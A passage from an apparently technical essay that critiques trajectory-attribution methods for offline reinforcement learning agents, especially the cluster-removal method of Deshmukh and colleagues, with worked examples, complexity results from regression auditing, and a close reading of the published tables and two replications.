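The choice of unit matters just as much. Removing each of the million recorded steps on its own would take almost six years on one GPU, even with the fastest code and no repeats. *Which Experiences Are Influential for RL Agents?* (Hiraoka, Wang and colleagues, 2024) describes how the computation grows for an agent that records one new step per update. After $I$ updates there are about $I$ steps to remove, and each removal requires $I$ updates of retraining, so the total is about $I^2$ updates. The paper estimates that leave-one-out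 would take 462 days for a simulated humanoid, compared with about one day for the estimation method it proposes.

Ten runs per removal may also be too few with this many removals. Suppose that retraining on the full data gives clearly different torques one time in ten. A pair with no effect then has about a 1 in 7,000 chance of giving different torques in at least six of its ten runs, so about 73 of the 499,500 pairs would do so by chance. Among the triples, one or two would give different torques in nine of their ten runs. Retraining another hundred times without each of those few candidates takes little compute, and anyone doing such a search should do it before showing a result to a user.

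Some problems between the driving task and HalfCheetah in size are small enough for an exact search with ordinary retraining. The grid world on which Deshmukh and colleagues tested their method has 60 trajectories, or 1,770 pairs and 34,220 triples. If one training run took a second, testing every set of up to three trajectories would take about ten hours. They say the direct search is feasible for a few small problems with discrete states and actions, but they grouped the grid-world trajectories into ten clusters instead, and they also used clusters on HalfCheetah. Finding the exact sets on the grid world would have given them a useful comparison for the clusters.

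### Why the usual shortcuts give no guarantee

Programmers would normally shorten a search like this by repeatedly halving the range. Suppose a developer ranks the trajectories by how suspicious they look and wants to know how many must be removed, starting with the most suspicious, before the action changes. If removing more trajectories could never undo the effect of removing fewer, the developer could find the number in about ten training runs by removing the top 500, then the top 250 or 750 depending on the result, and so on.

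But a larger removal can undo the effect of a smaller one, as in the earlier example with two 10s and two 5s. A developer who ranks those trajectories by return and starts by removing the top four sees no change, moves on to larger removals, and never learns that removing the two 10s would have been enough. Even if larger removals never undid the effect of smaller ones, the method would find only the smallest number of trajectories to remove from the top of that ranking. The smallest set overall might be spread throughout the ranking.

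Because one removal can undo the effect of another, retraining once without 500 trajectories and finding the agent's action unchanged rules out only that set of 500. If removals could not undo each other, the same retraining would rule out all $2^{500}$ subsets of those trajectories.

Greedy search is a more promising shortcut. It removes the trajectory with the largest effect, retrains, measures all the single effects again and removes the next. For HalfCheetah, a greedy search for a set of ten takes 9,955 removals, or about 5,100 GPU-hours with ten runs each and the fast code. Only the first thousand removals can be reused for all states. After that, a cheetah on its back and one in mid-stride need separate searches. Greedy search also needs a graded measure, such as the distance between torques or the gap between two action values. If the measure were only whether the action changes, every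 trajectory that has a duplicate would score zero and the search would have no basis for choosing which to remove.

A greedy search can go wrong even with a graded measure. Suppose "right" has returns of 15, 11, 7 and 3, with a mean of 9, and "left" has returns of 10, 0 and 0, with a mean of 3.3, so the agent goes right. Removing the 15 lowers the mean for "right" to 7, narrowing the gap by 2, while removing one of the 0s raises the mean for "left" to 5, narrowing the gap by only 1.7. The search therefore removes the 15. It then removes the 11, which again narrows the gap by 2, and then the 7. This lowers the mean for "right" to 3, and the agent goes left. Putting back any one or two of the three removed trajectories restores the original choice, so the set even passes the test for being minimal.

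Removing only the two trajectories that scored 0 would have raised "left" to 10 and changed the choice. The greedy search missed them because removing either one alone raises "left" by only 1.7, although removing the other afterwards raises it by 5. The two sets also explain the choice differently. The greedy set implies that the agent goes right because it did well there three times, while the exact set implies that it does so because it failed twice on the left. A developer who wants the agent to go left more often would learn more from the two failures.

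*Finding Most Influential Sets* (Konrad and Kuschnig, 2026) illustrates the same problem with a straight line fitted to five points. The point with the largest individual effect on the slope is not among the three whose joint removal changes it most. A greedy search removes that point first and can't reverse the choice, so it misses the most influential set of three.

Replaying a neural network's training without one trajectory takes much more compute than replaying the car's. Skipping an update in a table changes one entry, and the effect spreads only where a later target uses that entry. In a network, every update changes weights that all states share. Restarting from a snapshot saved before the removed trajectory first came up would skip very little of the training, because offline training draws its batches at random from the whole dataset. With 1,000 trajectories of equal length and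 256 steps in a batch, a given trajectory first turns up after four or five batches on average, out of a million. All later updates then start from different weights, so the rest of the original run can't be reused.

Fixing the random seed and the batch order makes such a retraining repeatable, like the car's replay. The result is then exact for that seed, but another seed may give a different set.

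### Exact answers for linear regression

Finding the smallest set can be easy even with this many subsets, as it is for the choice between two averages. For any given number of removals, taking the trajectories with the highest returns lowers the mean for "right" the most, and taking those with the lowest returns raises the mean for "left" the most. So for each total number of removals, the search only has to try every way of splitting it between "right" and "left". *Towards Practical Robustness Auditing for Linear Regression* (2023) gives an efficient exact algorithm for the equivalent problem in statistics, a regression on a single yes-or-no variable.

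Statisticians study these problems to learn whether a finding depends on a handful of cases. Huang, Burt and colleagues (2024), in *Approximations to worst-case data dropping*, describe a trial of small loans with over 16,500 households, in which removing 15 households reverses the sign of the result and makes it statistically significant. Earlier researchers found those 15 with an approximation. Checking every group of 16 households, at one second per analysis, would take more than $10^{46}$ years. Rubinstein and Hopkins (2024), in *Robustness Auditing for Linear Regression*, point out that data attribution poses the same problem, with the model's prediction for a new case in place of the finding. The smallest set of cases whose removal reverses the prediction is its explanation.

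For a line with a single slope, the exact answer is now cheap. Konrad and Kuschnig start from a formula for the change in the slope $\hat\beta$ after removing a set $S$:

$$\hat\beta - \hat\beta_{-S} = \frac{\sum_{i \in S} x_i r_i}{\sum_{i \notin S} x_i^2}.$$

Here $x_i$ is the position of point $i$, measured from the average, and $r_i$ is its vertical distance from the fitted line. The numerator adds up how strongly the removed points pull on the line, and the denominator measures how much the remaining points hold it in place. The search for the best set of $k$ points starts with a guess $\eta$ for the ratio, gives every point the score $x_i r_i + \eta x_i^2$, and takes the $k$ highest. It then computes the true ratio for that set, uses it as the next guess, and repeats until the set stays the same. This procedure provably ends with the best set, and each round takes time proportional to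 the number of points. The method also works with other variables in the regression, as long as the adjustment for those variables stays fixed when points are removed.

The problem becomes hard when several variables all have to be refitted after each removal. Moitra and Rohatgi (2022), in *Provably Auditing Ordinary Least Squares in Low Dimensions*, consider $n$ samples with $d$ variables and ask how few samples must be removed before one coefficient falls to zero. Trying all subsets takes time proportional to $2^n$. They give an exact algorithm that takes $n^{O(d^3)}$ time, which for a fixed number of variables grows far more slowly than $2^n$ but is still too slow to run in practice. They also prove that no exact algorithm runs in $n^{o(d)}$ time, so the exponent has to grow at least in proportion to the number of variables. This proof assumes the Exponential Time Hypothesis, an unproved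 but widely believed conjecture that certain logic puzzles take exponential time to solve. Both results are for a version in which a sample can also be removed in part, for instance by giving it half its weight.

In their work on most influential subsets, Hu and colleagues cite a related result for robust regression, that it is NP-hard to choose which samples to drop so that the rest fit best. A fast method for every case would also give fast methods for many other problems, and nobody has found one for any of them.

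These theorems carry over to reinforcement learning in one respect. Suppose every trajectory lasts a single step, and the critic is a weighted sum of features fitted by least squares. With suitable features, the difference in value between two actions in the chosen state is a single coefficient, and the agent changes its action when that coefficient changes sign. Finding the smallest leave-out set for this agent is the same as solving the regression problem. A method that was exact and fast for every dataset and every kind of agent would also have to solve the regression problem quickly, so we shouldn't expect one to exist, at least if trajectories can be removed in part.

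But the theorems concern the worst case, and real data are often easier. The HalfCheetah dataset may not be a hard case, and good approximate answers may still be possible. Approximations work fairly well in regression. Huang and colleagues tested several on synthetic and real data, checking whether each could find a set of under 1% of the data that reverses the result. Only greedy search passed every test. This task is easier than finding the smallest such set, and it probably matters more to someone debugging an agent. Hu and colleagues also found that remeasuring the effects after each removal helps with small neural networks, though they give no guarantee for that setting.

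The harder part is proving that no smaller set exists. Rubinstein and Hopkins do this for regression by computing a lower bound on the number of samples that must be removed. In one regression from a study of cash payments to poor families, with 4,543 samples, greedy search finds five whose removal reverses the sign, and their method proves in six seconds that no fewer would do. In another study, on whether dictatorships exaggerate their economic growth, greedy search needs 110 of 3,895 samples, but the proof only rules out sets smaller than 29, so the smallest set could have anywhere from 29 to 110 samples.

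No such proof exists for an ordinary neural network agent. The formulas behind these results describe exactly how a least-squares fit changes when samples are removed, and they have no counterpart for a critic and a policy each trained using the other over a million updates. A search on HalfCheetah can return twelve trajectories, and retraining can confirm that removing them changes the torques, but whether three others would have been enough remains unknown. A search that finds nothing is even less informative. The one that Yang and colleagues built for text classifiers sometimes returns no set, which doesn't mean that none exists.

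## Removing clusters of trajectories

Deshmukh and colleagues make the search feasible by sorting the recordings into about ten groups of similar behaviour and retraining the agent once without each group. They explain an action by identifying one of these groups. The first four of the method's five steps run once for each trained agent, and the fifth runs once for each action that needs an explanation.

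### From recordings to explanation policies

The first step turns each trajectory into an *embedding*, a list of numbers that places similar trajectories close together. It uses a sequence model, a neural network trained to predict the next item in a series, much as a language model predicts words. For every observation, action and reward that goes in, one vector comes out, so trajectory $j$ with $T$ steps gives $3T$ vectors. Its embedding is their average:

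$$t_j = \frac{1}{3T}\sum_{k=1}^{T}\left(e^{o}_{k,j} + e^{a}_{k,j} + e^{r}_{k,j}\right).$$

Deshmukh and colleagues took the idea of averaging vectors from language processing, where averaged word vectors often represent a sentence. An average can hide short events. If a cheetah stumbles for three steps in a 1,000-step recording, only 0.3% of the averaged vectors come from the stumble.

Cutting recordings into shorter pieces helps with this. The HalfCheetah items are the 25-step segments mentioned earlier. For Seaquest, an Atari game in which the player steers a submarine, Deshmukh and colleagues cut 717 trajectories into 30-step segments. They chose these lengths partly to suit the sequence models, ready-made transformers that accept inputs of limited size. In the grid world, they kept the 60 trajectories whole and trained a small recurrent network to encode them. Rishav, Nath and colleagues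 (2025), in *Behaviour Discovery and Attribution for Explainable Reinforcement Learning*, object that most methods of this kind treat a trajectory as a single unit although it often mixes several behaviours, which makes the explanation ambiguous. The objection applies most clearly to the grid world, but a fixed 25-step segment can also mix behaviours, for example by starting mid-fall and ending mid-stride.

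The second step clusters the embeddings with an algorithm from Pelleg and Moore's *X-Means* (2000). The algorithm finds cluster centres, tries splitting each cluster in two, and keeps a split only if the better fit outweighs a penalty for the extra cluster, so the user doesn't have to choose the number of clusters. It produced ten clusters for the grid world, eight for Seaquest and ten for HalfCheetah. Deshmukh and colleagues looked through them and described some as "taking long forward strides", "filling in oxygen" or "falling into the lava".

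The clusters still depend on settings. In pyclustering, the Python library they used, the algorithm starts from a random centre unless the user supplies one, so a second run could produce different clusters. The library also caps the number of clusters at 20 by default. Different clusters would mean removing different sets of trajectories, which could change the explanation for the same action of the same agent.

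The third step makes one embedding for a whole dataset. It adds up the embeddings of all the trajectories, divides by a constant $M$, and applies a *softmax*, which turns any list of numbers into positive numbers that sum to 1:

$$\bar s = \frac{1}{M}\sum_i t_i, \qquad \bar d_k = \frac{\exp(\bar s_k / T_{\text{soft}})}{\sum_l \exp(\bar s_l / T_{\text{soft}})}.$$

The index $k$ runs over the features of the embedding, and the temperature $T_{\text{soft}}$ controls how strongly the largest features dominate. The sum does not depend on the order of the trajectories, which is appropriate because a dataset has no inherent order. The method computes this embedding for the full data, $\bar d_{\text{orig}}$, and again with each cluster $c_j$ removed in turn, $\bar d_j$.

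In the fourth step, the agent trains from scratch once for each cluster $c_j$, on the data without that cluster. Each run uses the same algorithm, settings and initial weights as the original training run and produces an *explanation policy* $\pi_j$.

When the items are segments, removing a cluster cuts them out of the middle of recordings. The critic's target at the last step before a cut depends on the critic's estimate for the state where the removed segment began, and there may be no remaining recording that continues from that state. If the training code also marks the cut as the end of an episode, the critic learns that no further reward follows. Either way, removing the segments in which the cheetah gets up also changes what the agent learns from the segments just before them.

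### The selection rule

In the fifth step, the original policy and all the explanation policies each give an action for the state $s$. The rule first finds the clusters whose removal moves the action furthest:

$$K(s) = \arg\max_j\; d\big(\pi_{\text{orig}}(s),\, \pi_j(s)\big).$$

This is a set, because several clusters can tie for first place. Among those, the rule selects the cluster whose removal changes the dataset embedding least:

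$$c_{\text{final}}(s) = \arg\min_{k \in K(s)}\; W\big(\bar d_{\text{orig}},\, \bar d_k\big).$$

Here $W$ is the *Wasserstein distance*, which treats each embedding as a pile of sand spread over several positions. It is the work needed to turn one pile into the other, where work is the amount of sand moved times the distance it travels. Deshmukh and colleagues want the least change in the data that changes the behaviour, so they include this second criterion to stand in for "smallest" in "smallest leave-out set".

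### An example with four clusters

Suppose that an agent in a grid world moves right in a certain cell, and that its 60 training trajectories fall into four clusters. Each embedding has three features, and the temperature is 1. After division by $M$, the embeddings in the four clusters add up to (0.69, 0, 0), (0, 0.69, 0), (0, 0, 0.69) and (1, 1, 1). The sum for the full data is 1.69 in every feature, so the softmax gives each feature a third. Without cluster 1, the sum is (1, 1.69, 1.69). Since $e^{0.69}$ is about 2, the softmax gives the second and third features twice as much as the first, and the result is (0.2, 0.4, 0.4).

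| Cluster removed | Trajectories in it | Action | Dataset embedding | Distance $W$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| none | – | right | (0.33, 0.33, 0.33) | 0 |
| 1: reaching the far goal | 8 | up | (0.2, 0.4, 0.4) | 0.20 |
| 2: falling into lava | 14 | down | (0.4, 0.2, 0.4) | 0.13 |
| 3: reaching the near goal | 8 | right | (0.4, 0.4, 0.2) | 0.20 |
| 4: wandering about | 30 | right | (0.33, 0.33, 0.33) | 0 |

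If the distance between two actions is 1 when they differ and 0 when they are the same, clusters 1 and 2 tie at 1. Cluster 2 has the smaller data distance, so the method attributes the choice of "right" to its trajectories, which fall into lava. This makes sense if there is lava below the cell, because without those trajectories the agent never learns to avoid it.

But removing cluster 1 also changes the action, and cluster 1 has only eight trajectories, while cluster 2 has 14. The rule tested both and selected the larger one, because the distance between embeddings doesn't measure how much data is missing. In the extreme case, removing cluster 4 takes away half the dataset but leaves the embedding exactly the same, because a softmax depends only on the differences between features and cluster 4 adds equally to all three. If removing cluster 4 had also changed the action, the rule would have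 selected it over clusters 1 and 2.

### What the approximation saves and what it gives up

For HalfCheetah, the method needs 11 training runs, including the original. At 3.1 minutes a run with the fast code described earlier, these take about 34 minutes on one GPU. Repeating every run with ten seeds would take under six hours, compared with 517 hours for removing each of the 1,000 trajectories in turn. Explaining another action then takes almost no extra compute, since each of the 11 policies only has to produce its action for the new state.

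Removing similar trajectories as a group not only saves compute but can also reveal influence that removing them one at a time would miss. If only one of several near-duplicates is removed, the agent can still learn the same behavior from the others. Removing every recording in which the cheetah gets up can show that the agent depends on them. This gives an explanation that people can understand, which is that the agent applies these torques because it was trained on recordings of getting up.

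The tradeoff is that the method doesn't guarantee the smallest set, or one close to it. If 40,000 segments are split into ten clusters, each cluster averages 4,000 segments, as much data as a hundred full trajectories. If two trajectories are enough to account for an action, the method can at best return a cluster that contains them along with thousands of segments that make no difference. It can also miss them if removing the rest of the cluster cancels the effect of removing them, as removing the 5s cancelled the effect of removing the 10s in the earlier example.

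The method removes only one cluster at a time, so it cannot test sets of trajectories that span several clusters. Suppose some recordings show the cheetah getting up by pushing off with its front leg, and others show it rolling over first. The sequence model may well put these in separate clusters. If only one cluster is removed, the agent can still learn from the other that getting up leads to more reward, so it still kicks when it is on its back. Removing both clusters might change that action. *'Explaining RL Decisions with Trajectories': A Reproducibility Study* (Abdel Sadek, Nulli and colleagues, 2024) lists the restriction to one cluster per explanation as a key limitation. *TREX*, which adapts the method to agents with several objectives, such as speed and saving energy, still removes one cluster at a time. It scores each cluster by how its removal changes the agent's returns and uses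 no dataset embedding.

Lifting this restriction would now take fairly little computation. Ten clusters form 45 pairs, which take a little over two hours of training with the fast code. There are 1,022 combinations of clusters that can be removed while leaving some data, and training once without each would take about 53 hours. Searching all of them would find the fewest segments whose removal changes the action, provided that only whole clusters can be removed. Repeating each run ten times would take about as long as removing every trajectory individually.

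The clusters could also be smaller. Using a hundred clusters would require a hundred retrainings, or about five hours, and each cluster would hold only 400 segments on average. But the more finely the data is divided, the more likely it is that similar trajectories end up in different clusters, so that when one is removed, the agent can still learn the same behavior from the others. With one cluster per trajectory, the method is the same as leave-one-out.

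### When the data distance decides everything, or nothing

The rule's behavior depends heavily on the action distance $d$, which Deshmukh and colleagues do not specify beyond assuming a metric over the action space.

With discrete actions, the natural way to compare two actions is the one in the example, which treats them as either the same or different. Every cluster whose removal changes the action then ties for first place, and the data distance breaks the tie. The data distances depend only on the dataset, so whenever the same clusters tie, the same one is chosen, regardless of the state.

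In Seaquest this would make most of the explanations identical. Each of the eight removals changed the agent's action in 90% to 94% of states. Removing cluster 5 changed the action in 93% of states and changed the dataset embedding least, so with a same-or-different distance the rule would select cluster 5 for about 93% of the agent's decisions. Deshmukh and colleagues report that it selected cluster 5 for 31%. Unless the states they explained were very unusual, they must have used some other distance. The code may, for instance, have subtracted the game's numeric action labels. That would break most of the ties, but the labels are arbitrary, so a larger difference between two labels doesn't mean the actions are less alike.

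With continuous actions, by contrast, two explanation policies will almost never give torques at exactly the same distance from the original, so $K(s)$ contains a single cluster and the second criterion has no effect. For HalfCheetah, the rule in effect selects the cluster whose removal changes the torques most, however much data it contains. This probably favours large clusters, since removing more data tends to change the agent more, but the aim was to find a small set.

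Adding a tolerance would restore the second criterion. Abdel Sadek and colleagues had the same problem when checking whether two policies agree, and used NumPy's *isclose* function, which treats numbers as equal if they differ only slightly. Explanations need a larger tolerance. One could accept every cluster whose removal changes the torques by more than a threshold $\varepsilon$, then select the one with the fewest trajectories. That would match the definition of the smallest leave-out set much more closely than the published rule, which maximises the change in the action first.

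The rule also always selects a cluster to explain the action, even when removing any one cluster would leave the action unchanged. Suppose that in another cell of the example grid, the agent goes right whichever cluster is removed. All four action distances are then 0, so the clusters tie for the maximum, and the rule selects cluster 4 because its data distance is smallest.

This is likely to be common. In the grid world that Deshmukh and colleagues used, each removal changed the action in 2% to 14% of states. The ten shares add up to about 82%, so no removal changed the action in at least 18% of states. If they applied the rule as written with a same-or-different distance, it would select cluster 6 in all of those states, because removing that cluster changes the embedding least. One line of code would fix this by returning no cluster when the largest action distance is 0. For continuous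 actions, the line would have to compare the largest distance with the change that a new random seed causes.

### A distance that depends on the order of the features

For the Wasserstein distance, Deshmukh and colleagues cite a result about distributions on a line. Vallander (1973), in *Calculation of the Wasserstein distance between probability distributions on the line*, proved that in this case the least work equals the area between the two cumulative distributions. With the features at positions 1 to $n$, it is

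$$W(p,q) = \sum_{k=1}^{n-1}\left|\sum_{l=1}^{k}(p_l - q_l)\right|.$$

This makes sense for quantities such as heights or incomes, where the distance between positions is meaningful. Moving sand from position 1 to position 3 should count twice as much as moving it to position 2. But the features of an embedding have no meaningful order, so the first number is no closer in meaning to the second than to the ninetieth.

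The example shows that the order of the features can change the explanation. Removing cluster 1 lowers the first feature from 0.33 to 0.2, and removing cluster 2 lowers the second feature by the same amount. Cluster 2 gets the smaller distance because the second feature is in the middle, so the amount it loses doesn't have to move as far. Swapping the first two features in every embedding swaps the two distances, even though the trajectories, clusters, policies and actions stay the same. The method then attributes "right" to reaching the far goal instead of falling into lava.

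A programmer could also easily compute a different distance by accident. SciPy's *wasserstein_distance*, a standard function for distributions on a line, takes the positions as its main arguments and the amounts of sand as optional weights. If someone passes in the two embeddings as the main arguments, the function treats their entries as equally weighted positions. It then sorts the two lists before comparing them, ignoring which feature each number came from. In the example, removing cluster 1, 2 or 3 gives the same three numbers in a different order, so all three distances would be equal and the tie would remain. Deshmukh and colleagues don't specify the positions they used. Three of their ten HalfCheetah clusters do have the same data distance to four decimal places, and the rule doesn't cover ties between such clusters.

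Summing the absolute differences between matching features would remove the dependence on order. It would not help with cluster 4, because removing that cluster leaves the embedding unchanged, so the distance is zero however it is measured. Counting the trajectories in each cluster solves both problems and needs no dataset embedding.

### How the method picks the trajectories that people see

4,000 segments are too many for a person to look through, so the method needs one more selection before showing any. Deshmukh and colleagues show three items from the chosen cluster, picking those that match the context of the state and action being explained. They formally describe this as an optional step that selects the top few "using a pre-defined criteria", but give no formula for the match.

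This last selection involves no retraining. The three segments of a cheetah getting up from the floor come from a cluster whose removal changed the torques, but removing only those three would probably have no effect distinguishable from chance, because the cluster holds many more like them. The method selected them for their resemblance to the current situation, so the resemblance isn't further evidence that they influenced the action.

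Matching by context also makes it harder to show how distant experience shapes a decision, which is one of the main attractions of the approach. Deshmukh and colleagues stress this influence, and one of their grid-world explanations includes a trajectory far from the agent's cell. Within a cluster, however, matching favours recordings that look like the present state. If a cluster contained both cheetahs lying on their backs and cheetahs getting up from their bellies, a user asking about a cheetah on its back would mostly see others on their backs, even if the agent kicks because of what it learned from the ones getting up.

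A second replication, *Reproducibility Study of "Explaining RL Decisions with Trajectories"* (2024), adds a ranking of the trajectories within a cluster. Deshmukh and colleagues don't report retraining without the three displayed trajectories, which would test their influence directly and take one run per explanation, or ten with repeats.

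## What the tests of cluster removal found

Deshmukh and colleagues tested the method on the grid world, Seaquest and HalfCheetah. An appendix adds a second Seaquest agent, trained with another algorithm, and an agent for Breakout, another Atari game. Most of the results are tables of averages with one row per removed cluster. The grid-world results are the most convincing. In the two Atari games, the retrained agents disagreed with the original about as often as agents choosing actions at random would, whichever cluster was removed.

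### Agents and measures

In the grid world, the agent moves up, down, left or right. It earns 1 for reaching a goal, loses 1 for falling into lava and loses 0.1 for any other move. Deshmukh and colleagues trained it with model-based offline reinforcement learning, which first uses the recordings to learn a model of how the environment responds to actions, then uses that model to work out a policy. The other two main agents used SAC, and the Seaquest agent used a version of it for discrete actions.

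They compared each explanation policy with the original policy in three ways:

- The *initial value* is the estimated total of discounted reward from the start of an episode. They treat a higher estimate as the sign of a better policy.
- The *action contrast* is the share of states in which the two policies act differently or, for torques, the average squared difference.
- The *action-value difference* is the average gap, ignoring its sign, between the original agent's estimates for its own action and for the explanation policy's action.

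The paper also reports how often the selection rule picked each cluster, but not how many decisions were explained. The published shares are consistent with 124 decisions for Seaquest and 280 for HalfCheetah. The grid-world shares are 3/8, 1/8 and 4/8, so those results may rest on only eight decisions.

### Disagreement at the level of chance

The Seaquest submarine can stay still or move in eight directions, with or without firing, which makes 18 actions. Two agents acting at random would choose different actions 94% of the time. In the grid world and Breakout, which have four actions each, they would do so 75% of the time.

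| Environment | Clusters | Explanation policies that disagree with the original | Two random agents | Removals that raise the initial value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grid world | 10 | in 2–14% of states | 75% | 0 |
| Seaquest | 8 | in 90–94% | 94% | 2 |
| Breakout | 11 | in 67–76% | 75% | 2 |
| HalfCheetah | 10 | (continuous torques) | – | 3 |

At many moments in an Atari game, several actions are about equally good, so the agents could produce these numbers without playing at random. In Seaquest, the original agent's value estimates for its own action and for the explanation policy's action differed by between 1.6 and 1.9 on average, compared with its estimate of 86 for the start of the game. When estimates are this close, a slightly different critic will often give another action the highest estimate.

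Retraining noise is the simpler explanation for this pattern, although each of the eight clusters could really matter in nine states out of ten. The clusters are supposed to hold quite different behaviours, such as refilling oxygen and fighting at the surface, so it would be odd for them all to matter equally often, to within five percentage points. Without the same-data control, nobody can tell how much of the disagreement comes from the missing data. If retraining alone produces 90% disagreement, the Seaquest explanations have no causal basis.

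The HalfCheetah figures, which give the average squared difference in torques, range from 0.48 to 1.35. They are harder to interpret because the published formula doesn't make clear whether the squared differences are averaged or summed over the six torques. If they are averaged, two agents choosing every torque at random between −1 and 1 would score 0.67, and four of the ten explanation policies differ from the original by more than that. If they are summed, the random agents would score 4, so the removals had a much smaller effect.

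In the grid world, by contrast, the explanation policies kept the original action almost everywhere. The shares are multiples of 1/49, so there were probably 49 cells, and each removal changed the action in one to seven of them. Noise could still account for some of these changes, but the policy is stable, so the grid world is the only environment where the method's results are easy to take seriously.

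In all the environments, the tests also lack a comparison with removing a random group of trajectories as large as the cluster. This would show whether the agent changed because it lost a particular behaviour or because it had less data. Readers can't judge this from the results, since the published tables don't list cluster sizes.

### Estimated value after a removal

Deshmukh and colleagues write that the original policy's initial value matches or exceeds those of the explanation policies in all three main environments. They take this as a sign that the original agent benefits from having seen every behaviour. Their tables support that comparison only for the grid world. In Seaquest, the estimated initial value rises from 86.0 to 87.3 without cluster 5 and to 89.2 without cluster 7. In HalfCheetah, it rises from 131.5 to 133.5 without cluster 3, 138.8 without cluster 5 and 135.7 without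 cluster 7.

The largest of these increases is 5.5%. If we generously count increases this small as a "match", we must count small decreases too, and eight of the ten removals in the grid world lower the estimate by 0.5% or less.

The count of rises and falls is weak evidence because the comparison for every removal is the same single training run of the original agent. If removing a cluster had no effect and the estimates varied only by chance, the original would be equally likely to take any place in a ranking of the 11 runs. It would have a one in 11 chance of ranking first, as it did in the grid world, and the same chance of ranking fourth, as it did in HalfCheetah.

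Some of the falls are much larger. The HalfCheetah estimate drops to 83.6 without cluster 9, which the paper illustrates with a forward stride. It makes sense that a running agent would do worse without recordings of striding. The Seaquest estimate drops from 86 to 3 without cluster 3. These look like real effects, but one run of each test isn't enough to prove it.

A rise in the estimate doesn't show that the agent has improved, either. The paper illustrates Seaquest's cluster 5 with a submarine bursting after it hits an enemy. An agent that has seen fewer collisions may expect fewer of them, and so predict more reward while playing worse. Something like this happened to the driving agent described earlier, which never reached the goal in the full task after Irfan and colleagues removed its bad experiences. Scores from actual play would show whether the agent plays better or only expects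 more reward, but the comparisons use only estimates.

Deshmukh and colleagues report that action contrast and action-value difference are highly correlated in Seaquest and HalfCheetah, and conclude that the removals that change the action most lead to actions to which the original agent assigns low value. The correlation is 0.99 across HalfCheetah's ten clusters but only 0.45 across Seaquest's eight. Without Seaquest's cluster 3, it falls to −0.58, though with only seven points that negative correlation could easily be chance.

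Even the correlation of 0.99 provides little evidence about attribution. Training pushes an actor towards the torques its critic rates highest, so moving away from them usually lowers the rating, and moving further usually lowers it more. Adding random noise to the torques would probably produce a similar correlation even if no data were removed.

### The clusters that the rule selects

In Seaquest, the selection rule rarely picked the cluster that mattered most to the agent, though it should pick such clusters often if it works as intended. Removing cluster 3 changed the action in more states than any other removal, led to the largest action-value difference and reduced the initial value almost to zero. The rule selected cluster 3 for four of the 124 decisions, fewer than any other cluster. It selected clusters 5 and 7, whose removal raised the initial value, for 71 of them.

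The data distance, which the rule uses to break ties, explains most of this. Clusters 5 and 7 have the smallest distances, and cluster 3 has one of the largest. Ranking the eight clusters from smallest to largest distance gives almost the same order as ranking them by how often the rule selected them.

The same thing happened in Breakout. The most frequent explanation, given for 13 of what appear to be 42 decisions, was a cluster that Deshmukh and colleagues describe as "depletion of a life". They find this insightful because avoiding the loss of a life is important in the game. But removing this cluster changed the agent's action least often of all 11 removals. The cluster also has the smallest data distance, and the four clusters with the smallest distances account for 36 of the 42 explanations. The frequencies therefore mostly reflect a property of the dataset embedding, which makes them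 a poor guide for a developer who wants to know which experiences influenced the agent most.

Ties should hardly ever occur in HalfCheetah, so the data distance can't be the reason there. The rule chose cluster 7 most often, for a fifth of the decisions, even though removing it had the second-smallest average effect on the torques. Removing cluster 9 had by far the largest average effect, but the rule chose it for only 16% of the decisions. This could happen if cluster 7 matters a great deal in a few situations and hardly at all elsewhere. That would make cluster 7 interesting to examine, but it isn't among the three clusters that the paper illustrates.

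For the grid world, Deshmukh and colleagues report that clusters about reaching goals and avoiding lava had the most effect. The claim about goals fits the paper's table. The rule attributes three-eighths of the decisions to cluster 3, which they illustrate with a journey through the middle of the grid to a goal, and removing that cluster lowers the initial value more than removing any other. But the rule never selected cluster 9, which they label "falling into lava", although removing it changed the action in seven of the 49 cells, the joint highest number. Cluster 9's data distance is more than ten times that of any other cluster except cluster 0, so the rule would pass over it in almost every tie. Other clusters evidently also contain falls into lava, because one of the paper's examples attributes a move down to a trajectory that ends in lava.

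### A second algorithm with the same numbers

To test whether the explanations depend on the learning algorithm, Deshmukh and colleagues trained another Seaquest agent on the same data with batch-constrained Q-learning (BCQ), which keeps the agent to actions that are reasonably common in the recordings. The rule picked cluster 5 for 32% of this agent's decisions and 31% of the SAC agent's, and cluster 7 for 24% and 26%. The researchers conclude that the method gives consistent insights across algorithms.

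The data distances are identical for the two agents because they depend only on the recordings. If those distances largely determine which cluster the rule selects, the frequencies will be similar for almost any two agents.

The action contrasts are also identical for the two agents to four decimal places. For clusters 0 to 7, they are 0.9249, 0.8976, 0.9233, 0.9395, 0.8992, 0.9254, 0.9238 and 0.9249. These numbers come from comparing trained policies, and two different algorithms would be very unlikely to produce the same eight. The most likely explanation is that the column from one table was copied into the other by mistake. These disagreement rates therefore describe at most one of the two agents and can't support a claim that the algorithms agree.

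The initial values differ between the two tables, and they suggest that different clusters matter. Without cluster 3, the SAC agent's estimate falls by 97% and the BCQ agent's by 19%, which is one of its smaller drops. The BCQ agent's estimate falls most without cluster 1, by 57%, and no removal raises it. The original agents' estimates for the start of the same game also differ, at 86 for SAC and 1.39 for BCQ. Unless the two training runs scaled the rewards differently, at least one of these critics is badly wrong. It is probably SAC's, because SAC has no protection against overrating actions that are missing from the data.

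### Trajectories that never pass through the cell

In the best-known example from Deshmukh and colleagues, the agent moves right in grid cell (1,1). The method returns three trajectories for this decision, only one of which passes through the cell. The researchers argue that distant experience can therefore significantly influence a decision, and that reinforcement learning needs explanations that can find it.

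The general claim is almost certainly true. It follows from how a critic learns, and the exact replays of the driving agent support it. The grid-world example adds little evidence, because the retraining removed the whole cluster at once, including the trajectory that passes through (1,1). That trajectory alone may have caused the entire change. Retraining with only the two distant trajectories removed would show whether they had any effect, and it would take very little time on a grid this small.

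In the slides for their replication, Abdel Sadek and colleagues call the original evidence for this claim weak, though they could reproduce it. They added a measure of distance on the grid to replace the visual impression with a number, and report that it further supports the claim. This improves on three hand-picked pictures, but it can only establish that the attributed trajectories lie far from the cell. Testing whether the agent would have moved right without them requires retraining it with those trajectories removed and the nearby ones kept.

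### Two attempts to repeat the results

Both replications appeared in *Transactions on Machine Learning Research* in 2024. Abdel Sadek and colleagues tested four claims from the original paper in the grid world, Seaquest, HalfCheetah and Breakout, and in Q\*bert, an Atari game the original paper didn't use. They found partial support for three of the claims and could not support the fourth, which concerns the human study.

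Abdel Sadek and colleagues tested the claim that removing data lowers the initial value. Their results varied by environment, which they count as partial support. The original tables vary in the same way, with no rises in the value in the grid world and three in HalfCheetah. Chance would also produce varied results if most removals had little consistent effect on the estimate.

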